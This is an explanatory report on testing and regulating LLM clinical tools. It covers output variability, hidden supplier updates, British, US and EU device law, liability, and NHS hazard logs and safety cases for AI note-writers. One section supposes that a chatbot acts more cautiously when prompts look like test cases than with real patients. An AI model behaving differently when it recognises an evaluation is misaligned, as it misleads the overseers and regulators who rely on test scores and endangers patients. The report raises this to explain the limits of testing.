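Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrasing changed clinical LLMs' performance by 8–50% and the order of information changed it by 5–18%. Newer models can be much more consistent. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured agreement across differently worded prompts on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the more complex of two settings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 0.947, while weaker models did considerably worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that a cheaper model will be as robust as the one in a published study.

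Hidden settings are harder to deal with. Researchers usually test an LLM through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, while patients use a chatbot with the supplier's instructions built in. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to the same versions of GPT through both the API and the chatbot, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the chatbot asked the patient for more information in 76% of runs and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, the chatbot did so in 52% of runs and the API in 77%. Adjusting the API results for GPT-5.4 by the difference found in GPT-5.3 would therefore have made them less representative of the chatbot.

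The medical content differed less. For GPT-5.3, the clinical concepts in two answers overlapped by about 65% when the answers came by the same route and 62% when they came by different routes. But Pu and colleagues asked single questions in new conversations, without saved memory or connected medical records, so answers probably vary more in real use. They mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs. Outside researchers have no practical way to recreate such a conversation at scale.

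### Answers without an answer sheet

A biopsy can confirm whether a scan shows cancer, but there is no comparable test of whether a discharge summary is good. Many different summaries of one hospital stay would be acceptable, and a fluent one may omit the most important allergy. For this reason, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, separates accuracy, safety and usefulness. A response can be accurate but dangerous, or accurate and safe but too complicated for the patient to follow.

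Some clinical decisions have no agreed answer. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested LLMs on four decisions of this kind, where hospital doctors also differ. Individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time when given the same case five times. Counting errors would be difficult because two opposite recommendations might both be defensible, but the patient's treatment could still depend on which run the doctor saw.

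The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. This is reasonable, but the score then depends on which clinicians are chosen. If six of ten specialists would restart a blood thinner after a bleed and four would wait, a model that always recommends restarting will agree with the majority every time. On a panel of GPs, the majority might choose to wait. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that manufacturers must derive their pass marks from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA paper does not explain how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

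### Uses nobody tested

An LLM can attempt thousands of tasks, including reading a scan for lung cancer and summarising a consultation, whereas a dedicated lung cancer scan reader can do only the first. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues observe that traditional evaluation works well for one task but not for hundreds or thousands. They recommend testing common misuse as well as intended use.

Blease and colleagues surveyed British GPs and found that many used ChatGPT and some asked generative AI for possible diagnoses. These doctors could infer almost nothing about a tool's diagnostic advice from a test showing that it summarises letters well. MedTech Dive lists open-ended inputs and multiple tasks among the features of generative devices that make the limits of their intended use hard to know.

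Manufacturers can make a model easier to test by restricting what it does. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, combines an LLM conversation with a fixed clinical protocol, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The protocol limits what the conversation can lead to. Such devices are very rare, and MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

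### Hidden updates and other kinds of drift

Hospitals often reach an LLM through a supplier's servers, so the supplier can change it without the hospital installing anything. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* notes that these updates can alter the answers to identical prompts and are not always visible to users. A device manufacturer that rents its model from another company may be in the same position. The FDA is asking how manufacturers can detect and respond to such changes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

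Hidden updates can make an old test impossible to repeat. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, researchers gave the models each case once, in February 2026. When they revised the paper months later, they decided not to repeat the test to measure random variation, because the suppliers might have changed the models in the meantime. A different answer could then have been due to either an update or chance.

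An update is only one source of drift, and rerunning the original test will miss most of the others:

| What changes | Hypothetical example | Would the original test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or data | A laboratory starts reporting results in different units | No, the test cases still have the old units |
| The right answer | A new guideline recommends a different first drug | Only if someone rewrites the answer key |
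| How people use the tool | Doctors begin pasting in whole records instead of short questions | No, the test still contains short questions |
| The product | The supplier replaces the model or edits its hidden instructions | Often, if the effect is larger than normal variation |

The way people use a chatbot is especially likely to change. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect people to keep changing their prompts as they gain experience with a model.

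Random variation can also hide the effects of an update. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* compared three runs of one model on 408 yes-or-no style classifications. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of the classifications, so 14 to 20 differed. If an update changed ten more, a hospital would have trouble noticing unless it already knew the normal range.

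### Models that may recognise a test

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, in which case a high score partly measures memory. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues give this as one reason why exam-style benchmarks cannot establish how a model will perform in practice.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Test cases tend to include every relevant fact and have no spelling mistakes. Suppose a chatbot advises going to hospital in every textbook case of chest pain, but reassures a man who types that his chest is "a bit tight after a curry". If the tidy wording of the test cases prompts the extra caution, the score will overstate how safely the chatbot handles real patients, and repeating the same test will not correct the error.

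Pu and colleagues found a related effect that did not involve test recognition. They selected ChatGPT's health mode for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health, such as a relative's. A parent asking about a sick child might therefore get a different service from the one a tester examined.

### How far the usual remedies go

Running each case many times, or repeated sampling, is the obvious remedy for randomness, and it works well for estimating how often a model gives a particular answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether LLMs support clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three identical runs, and the average is a better guide than any single score. Rare errors need far more runs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain case once in 50 runs on average, five runs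 have only about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance takes about 150 runs. Extra runs also don't test the model on more patients, and a clinician usually sees a single answer rather than the average.

Drugs and ordinary software can also behave differently in practice than in testing. A drug trial may exclude the frail patients who later take the drug, a software package may clash with one hospital's record system, and doctors vary too. This is a good argument for monitoring after launch and against demanding perfect predictability from AI. But unlike a tablet's ingredients, a generative model may change without its users knowing. Lenz notes that after release, a design change triggers new checks under US quality rules, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change to trigger them. Plans that regulators approve in advance can cover expected updates, but *From task-specific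 networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that such plans need a documented update process, which suppliers of closed models often do not reveal.

Freezing the model version deals with hidden updates more directly. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, lock the weights and record every prompt and setting, as *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital can use a version only as long as the supplier keeps it available. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, and by early August ChatGPT no longer offered it.

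A model that is never updated can still give varying answers, and doctors can still use it for things nobody tested. It also keeps its faults and becomes outdated. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which updating a model that predicts acute kidney injury improved its performance, so a hospital that refuses every update may be choosing the less accurate version.

None of these remedies gives outsiders access to the product that patients use. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require an API that reproduces the consumer chatbot, including its hidden settings. Without one, independent researchers can test a frozen API model thousands of times and still miss a fault that appears only in the consumer app.

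## Working out which laws and accreditation rules apply

Most of the legal duties around an AI-enabled clinical service can be settled by asking four questions in order: whether the software is a medical device, which risk class it is in, what the manufacturer must show, and what the deployer must do. The answers depend far more on the product's intended use than on whether it contains an LLM. They can differ greatly between two hypothetical products: a note-writer that drafts a summary of each consultation for a GP to correct, and a treatment adviser, an LLM that reads a patient's record and recommends a drug and dose to the doctor.

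### Is the software a medical device?

In British law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The treatment adviser clearly qualifies, but the ordinary note-writer does not, according to the MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026). A tool is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter from existing information, or suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud. The same applies to turning the conversation into structured entries for a clinician to confirm, so a tool that mistakenly records a father's illness as his daughter's may not be a device either.

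Small changes to the product can reverse the answer. The MHRA gives these examples of note-writers that are devices:

- A summariser with an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses or treatments. An on-screen warning that the feature does not replace normal diagnosis makes no difference.
- An agent that saves its notes without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them.
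- A plain summariser whose manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The last product has the same functions as one that the MHRA says is not a device. Either could drop the word "null" from a test result, however it is marketed. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects to this reliance on marketing and fears that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say that doctors are not trained to judge the accuracy of these products.

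The MHRA can reasonably reply that if clinical usefulness alone made software a device, a digital textbook and a program that takes minutes at specialist meetings would both count. The regulator is also interpreting a law that already defines devices by their purpose, so the critics' objection is really to the law. They are still right that the definition is a poor guide to risk.

Manufacturers must check again which rules apply whenever they add a feature. A summariser's invented diagnosis does not by itself change the product's intended purpose, but MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce known hazards like this through design before relying on warnings.

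In the United States, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the basis for FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the exemption, which has four conditions. In plain terms, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors;
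2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
3. support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The treatment adviser can probably meet the first three, but the fourth is harder for an LLM. If the tool shows the guideline passage and the kidney results behind a recommended dose, a doctor can check both. An explanation the model writes with its answer is weaker, because it may sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached the answer. Urgency also matters, because a doctor treating a cardiac arrest has no time for such checks. A chatbot that gives the same advice straight to patients cannot use the exemption, because its users are not health professionals.

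The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. It now generally tolerates software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, whereas its 2022 guidance treated a single recommendation as a reason to regulate. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA did not seek public comment first and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI. Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves how an LLM could satisfy the fourth condition.

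In the United States, other parts of the same Act exclude administrative and record-keeping software from its definition of a device. An AI tool that only documents the visit is therefore probably not a device, but one that adds its own diagnosis needs to be reassessed.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines devices by intended purpose, but how it applies to AI scribes is less settled. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* suggests that this uncertainty may explain why the MHRA confined its July guidance to Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so a hospital in Belfast cannot rely on the MHRA guidance.

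### Which risk class?

Britain and the EU both sort devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. The boundary between Classes I and IIa matters most for software, because manufacturers declare for themselves that ordinary Class I products meet the rules, while an outside body must certify products in Class IIa and above.

Great Britain still uses classification rules from an old EU directive. Under these, software that allows "direct diagnosis" is normally in Class IIa, and most other software is in Class I. MHRA reads "direct diagnosis" broadly, so it would include a tool that estimates the probability of a disease if staff are meant to rely on that estimate when they choose treatment. A treatment adviser that works out what is wrong with the patient should therefore be in Class IIa. An adviser that only chooses the drug and dose after a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis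 could still make a fatal dosing error, but its manufacturer could argue that it belongs in Class I because it diagnoses nothing.

The EU has largely closed that gap. Under Rule 11 of its current regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The same dosing tool might therefore enter the British market on its manufacturer's own declaration but need an outside assessment in Ireland.

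The United States sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A manufacturer can usually get a Class II device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An LLM that recommends treatment may have no close equivalent, in which case the manufacturer can use the De Novo route for new devices of low or moderate risk. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

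| | Note-writer that only summarises | LLM that recommends treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device | Device; Class IIa if it supplies decisive diagnostic information, otherwise arguably Class I |
| United States | Probably not a device | Exempt if it meets all four conditions; otherwise a device, probably Class II or III |
| European Union | Depends on intended purpose; unsettled in practice | Device in Class IIa, IIb or III, and high-risk under the AI Act |

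### What must the manufacturer show?

For a device in Britain or the EU, the manufacturer must prepare technical documentation, a risk assessment and a clinical evaluation, which gives evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. It must also keep collecting evidence after launch. Britain strengthened this duty with regulations that took effect in June 2025. They require manufacturers to run a surveillance plan for each device and report serious incidents, and they also cover Class I devices.

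The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The treatment adviser meets this test, but an ordinary Class I product does not. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must also show, for instance, that the training data are suitable, that the system keeps logs and that a person can oversee it. The manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one file for a single assessment.

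The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed a larger change, which would apply the high-risk requirements to medical devices only through device law. Many summaries still give the original dates, so anyone planning a launch should work from the Act's current consolidated text. Obligations on suppliers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

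In the United States, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. It covers the data used for training and testing, performance in different groups of patients, and plans for monitoring after launch. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve certain updates in advance. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect drift, but the request imposes no duties.

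On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

A note-writer that is not a device does not have to come with any of this device evidence, so the buyer has to ask for evidence in the contract. Suppliers have also been confused about whether these tools count as devices. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS, an LLM note-writer, as a self-declared Class I device, although the guidance of July 2026 places tools that only summarise outside device law. England's NHS keeps a registry of note-writer suppliers. 8fold Governance's *MHRA Ambient Voice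 Technology Guidance 2026* advises buyers that the registry no longer requires every supplier to declare conformity with device law, so buyers must check for themselves whether a product's functions make it a device.

### What must the deployer do?

A deployer has duties even when the software is not a device. Recordings and notes of consultations are health data, so privacy law applies to them in all three places. In England, national standards also require health organisations to assess the clinical risks of software they deploy. The MHRA's July guidance leaves the safe use of note-writing software that is not a device to NHS England, which requires users to check every draft.

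Under the AI Act, a European hospital that uses a high-risk system such as the treatment adviser will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for investigating some harms, since a patient may not learn of a missed diagnosis for years.

Deployers in the United States face both federal rules and state laws that vary. A 2024 federal rule required most health organisations to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision-support tools, starting in May 2025. Since January 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients have had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reviews the message first. Texas has required health providers to tell patients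 when they use AI in their treatment since January 2026. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that stops AI from providing psychotherapy independently. Recording laws also affect AI note-writing tools, because some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording.

The Joint Commission, the US hospital accreditor, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance has seven elements, shown here with hypothetical examples for a note-writer:

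| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance structures | A named committee can suspend the tool |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Staff tell patients about the recording before it starts |
| Data security and data use protections | The contract bars the supplier from selling transcripts |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Reviewers compare a monthly sample of notes with the recordings |
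| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | The hospital shares an error without identifying itself or the patient |
| Risk and bias assessment | Testers compare error rates for patients with different accents |
| Education and training | Doctors practise finding omissions in drafts |

This checklist is sensible and covers tools that device law leaves out. But it is voluntary and lets each hospital decide how much monitoring or training is enough. A hospital could say it monitors quality whether it reads five notes a month or five hundred.

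### Britain's 44 recommendations

The National Commission, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, examined whether Britain's existing rules suit AI. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN reports that 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance standards, 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after launch. People who answer a call for evidence choose to take part, often because they are dissatisfied, so these figures do not measure opinion across the health service.

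The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It found that many manufacturers had declared their own AI products to be Class I, which leaves regulators with little understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. It wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that reflects clinical risk. Some products now in Class I, possibly including a dosing tool like the one described above, would then need more than self-registration before use.

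New models would get staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A manufacturer would first release a model under close supervision, perhaps only in hospitals that had shown they were ready, and would gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. The treatment adviser might start in three hospitals, with a pharmacist checking every recommendation, and move to ordinary use once its error rate was known.

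Other recommendations apply after launch. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, and the MHRA could fine those that broke the law. According to the MHRA, the public could look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. The Commission also proposes that manufacturers, health organisations, professionals and regulators share responsibility, with contracts that state which risk controls the seller and the buyer must each provide. The aim is to stop frontline staff from bearing all the responsibility once a product is in use.

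The government has accepted every recommendation, but acceptance does not change the law. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| 2027 | Consultation on which AI products are devices, and in which class |
| By spring 2027 | Full plan for all 44 recommendations, with dates and responsibilities |
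| No date given | Staged authorisation, which the government is exploring |

Until new rules take effect, manufacturers and hospitals must follow the existing device regulations, the 2025 surveillance duties and the July 2026 note-writer guidance. Meanwhile, the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, in which companies and regulators test approaches on real products, has three more years of funding. Its next phase will focus on monitoring after launch.

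### Lighter entry and the cost of monitoring

There is a good case for approving AI products sooner and monitoring them more closely in use. Tests before launch are poor predictors of how generative models will behave, and a long approval process can leave patients with an outdated version. Real use also supplies far more cases than a trial. Few manufacturers could collect the 150,000 notes needed to rule out an error rate above 1 in 50,000 before launch, but a large hospital group might produce that many within weeks.

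However, someone has to check those notes. At three minutes each, checking 150,000 notes would take 7,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for four people. Automated checks could reduce the work, but hospitals would have to test those checks too. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, told MHRA that the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

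The MHRA's funding is also uncertain. An earlier advisory report called for a long-term funding commitment so that the agency could regulate AI devices properly. In the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, ministers accepted this only "in principle" and referred to appropriate funding for all of the agency's functions, which falls short of a guaranteed budget for AI.

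Enforcement is a separate weakness. ABHI, which represents health technology companies in Britain, told the MHRA that enforcement had been especially hard to see among self-declared Class I products. It argued that traditional enforcement is designed for tangible failures, while software tends to cause harm indirectly, through misleading output or too much trust. The criticism is more persuasive because ABHI's members would bear some of the cost of stricter enforcement. But careful companies also have an interest in it, since rivals who ignore the rules can undercut them.

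Staged authorisation could deal with part of this problem if permission expired automatically when either the manufacturer or the hospitals failed to deliver the promised evidence. A missed report would then stop the rollout without anyone having to open an enforcement case. The American changes of January 2026 offer less protection. Software that meets the four conditions is exempt from the FDA's reporting duties, so any monitoring depends largely on the hospital.

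### Who may be liable for wrong advice?

Suppose an AI treatment adviser recommends taking methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day instead of once a week. The doctor accepts the advice, and the patient is poisoned. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly reason about liability from older rules on negligence and faulty products.

The doctor is the most obvious person to blame. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, and whether their view is logically defensible. Weekly dosing of methotrexate is basic knowledge, so having relied on the software would be a weak defence. It might be stronger if the error lay in a calculation that no doctor could reasonably check. In an NHS hospital, the patient would normally claim against the trust, which is legally responsible for its employees' negligence. The trust could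 also be directly at fault if it had given staff no training or ignored earlier reports of the same error.

The patient might also sue the manufacturer over a defective product. British law on this dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. The EU has settled that question in its own law with a new directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases they will be able to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should help patients who could never reconstruct what an LLM did on a particular day.

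In the United States, state law governs most claims for malpractice and defective products, but a product's regulatory status can decide who pays. If a device has gone through full premarket approval, federal law blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer. This protection is much weaker for devices that the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones, and it doesn't apply to products that fall outside device law.

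Manufacturers will often reply that they told the doctor to check the output. That argument is stronger if the product made checking practical, for instance by displaying the weekly dose from the official drug label beside its own recommendation. A contract can settle how the hospital and the manufacturer divide the cost, but it cannot normally take away the patient's right to sue either one. The National Commission wants health departments to ensure that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, and the government has agreed to work on this.

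## Listing the hazards and writing the safety case

An English health organisation that deploys a note-writer has to work out how the tool could hurt patients, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. Two NHS standards cover this work, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for deployers, and both call for a hazard log and a clinical safety case. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the hazard log records each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the remaining risk. The safety case is the argument, based on that record, that the product is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

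A manufacturer can give the same safety case to every customer, but each deployer must write its own, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Local conditions can greatly change the risks. An AI note-writing tool that works well in a quiet consulting room may do badly in an emergency department where three people are talking at once.

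### The procedure

Suppose a group of GP practices wants to introduce a note-writer. The group's clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, would lead six steps.

1. *Describe the service and workflow.* The team maps the path from the microphone to the filed note, including who reads the note later and what staff do when the software is down.
2. *Find hazards with clinicians.* A GP knows that patients often mention drugs they stopped taking years ago, which an engineer might not consider. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends involving clinicians this early because later safety work depends on the hazards found here. For note-writers, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* offers a starting list, which includes missing information, excessive trust in the draft, and a patient's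 hypothetical remark that becomes a confirmed diagnosis.
3. *Rate severity and likelihood.* The likelihood scale in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* runs from "very low" to "very high", and its top severity class, "catastrophic", includes the deaths of several patients. A grid turns the two ratings into one risk score.
4. *Choose controls.* Changes to the design come first, such as highlighting any drug in the draft that differs from the patient's medication list. Training and warnings are weaker, because they rely on busy people remembering them.
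5. *Rate what remains.* The team repeats the rating with the controls in place. It also looks for hazards that the controls create. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output filter that suppresses correct answers.
6. *Name who accepts the remaining risk.* This should be someone with the authority to refuse, such as the medical director. If the safety officer both writes the case and accepts the risk, nobody has checked the officer's judgement.

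A pilot needs the same work. NHS England's guidance allows pilots of up to four months but does not exempt the supplier from the standards during that time.

### Current status of the standards

The NHS introduced its two standards in 2009. The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018, before note-writers used LLMs. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" these versions, a weaker duty than having to comply, although NHS guidance for developers calls the standards legally required. A duty to comply with new information standards took effect in July 2025, and since February 2026 it can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards.

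The consultation on that revision closed on 11 September 2026, and the 2018 versions remain in force until new ones replace them. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers. All 11 groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and identified AI governance as a gap.

Manufacturers of medical devices also use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. ISO (2019) published the current edition and confirmed it in 2025. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, since a risk that is reasonable in a cancer treatment may be unacceptable in a thermometer.

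In June, ISO (2026) added guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, which makers of scan readers can use. The guidance excludes devices that use LLMs or other generative AI, so the maker of an LLM that recommends treatment has to adapt the general standard without tailored guidance.

### Two ways of finding hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a product or process part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would follow and whether anyone would notice. For a note-writer, the parts might be the microphone, the speech recognition, the labelling of speakers, the summariser and the link to the patient record. Many teams score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. Many of the studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* treat the resulting ranking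 mainly as a qualitative way to compare failures, even though the numbers look precise.

Hospitals have long used FMEA. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in children's hospital care, found it effective at revealing possible failures. However, teams had adapted the method so freely that their results were hard to compare. FMEA also takes a lot of staff time. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* describes a quicker alternative, the Structured What If Technique, in which a team brainstorms from prompts. One prompt might be "what if the patient's daughter does most of the talking?"

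Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find unsafe actions and missing feedback. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the method is based on the idea that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four stages. The team first lists the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, identifies how each control action could be unsafe, and works out why that might happen.

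The action "the GP approves the draft" can go wrong in several ways. The GP might not approve the draft at all, so the note never reaches the record. The GP might approve it too early, before the software has processed the last minute of the consultation, when the patient mentioned an allergy. The GP might also approve it with the wrong patient's record open. When the team asks why a GP might approve a bad draft, it may find that nobody tells GPs about errors they approved earlier, so they have no reason to read more carefully.

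STPA can also identify hazards in which nothing fails. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applied it to radiotherapy that adjusts during treatment, and one hazard it lists is that the adjustment does not improve the patient's outcome or quality of life. The analysis links this hazard only to reputational damage for the department. A patient might well have classified it differently, which is a good reason to include one on the analysis team.

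The two methods are likely to find different hazards in the same note-writer:

| Hypothetical hazard | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The software hears "fifty milligrams" instead of "fifteen" | Likely to find it | May record only "wrong drug detail" |
| The GP files a correct note in the wrong patient's record | May miss it, since no part failed | Likely to find it |
| The supplier replaces the model without telling the practices | May miss it | Likely to find it, as missing feedback |
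| A GP pastes the transcript into a public chatbot for advice | Likely to miss it | Will miss it if the chatbot is not on the diagram |

FMEA is particularly hard to apply to LLMs. A team can list the ways a microphone fails, but "the summariser writes something wrong" covers thousands of different errors with very different consequences. STPA handles the surrounding workflow better, but it doesn't estimate how often anything goes wrong.

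STPA can also take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. At 15 minutes each, the scenarios alone would take 80 hours. The paper proposes using LLMs to help draft the scenarios. This could save time, but the drafting tool then needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards including unlogged LLM calls and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

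A small deployer could reasonably use FMEA or structured brainstorming for errors in the draft, and keep STPA for the few actions that change a record or a treatment.

### A worked hazard log entry

Suppose the practices produce 40,000 notes a year with the note-writer. All the figures in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A draft note has a wrong or missing drug detail, such as an omitted penicillin allergy |
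| Possible causes | Misheard drug name; speakers confused; detail lost in the summary |
| Possible harm | A clinician prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to, or the wrong dose |
| Severity | Major, because one patient could die |
| Before review | 0.5% of notes, or 200 a year; 10 would change treatment |
| Existing control | The GP checks every draft against their memory of the consultation |
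| After review | 40 wrong notes and 2 changed treatments a year |
| Further control | Highlight differences between the draft and the medication list |
| Accepted by | Medical director, for six months or until the model changes |

The calculation behind the entry is

changed treatments = notes × error rate × share missed in review × share that changes treatment.

If review catches 80% of the errors, 20% get through, so the result is 40,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2 a year. The share that review catches has a large effect:

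| Share caught in review | Wrong notes left | Changed treatments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 2 |
| 40% | 120 | 6 |

If clinicians catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the share that gets through rises from 20% to 60%, and the number of changed treatments triples. The manufacturer would then have to cut the error rate by two-thirds to get back to two changed treatments a year. The practices therefore need to measure how many errors their own clinicians catch.

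The estimate in this entry also depends on GPs catching dangerous errors as readily as harmless ones. They may not, since a missing allergy leaves nothing on the screen to notice. If GPs caught 80% of all errors but only half of the 10 a year that would change treatment, they would miss five of those 10 instead of two.

Likelihood ratings can mislead too. Two changed treatments in 40,000 notes is one in 20,000, which could be rated "very low". But if such events occur independently at an average of two a year, the chance of at least one in any year is about 86%, which could be rated "high". Both ratings are correct, so whoever writes the log has to state whether each rating is per note or per year.

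A changed treatment will not always injure the patient, and GPs' own notes also contain drug errors. If an audit found such errors in 1% of the notes GPs typed themselves, the note-writer might be an improvement even with review at 40%, provided GPs do not catch most of their own mistakes later. The medical director should see that comparison before deciding.

### From the log to a safety case

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case starts with a claim, gives an argument for it and supports the argument with evidence. A much-shortened case for the note-writer might look like this:

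| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The note-writer is acceptably safe for routine consultations at these practices | The team looked for hazards systematically and reduced each to a level the medical director accepts | Workflow map, hazard log and signed acceptance |
| Drug errors rarely change treatment | Errors are uncommon and GPs catch most of them | Audit of 600 drafts against recordings; review exercise with planted errors |
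| It is safe for patients with strong accents or speech difficulties | Their drafts have no more serious errors than other patients' | Separate audit of their consultations |
| Staff will notice if it gets worse | The supplier announces updates and the practices repeat the audit | Contract, monitoring plan and a limit for suspending use |

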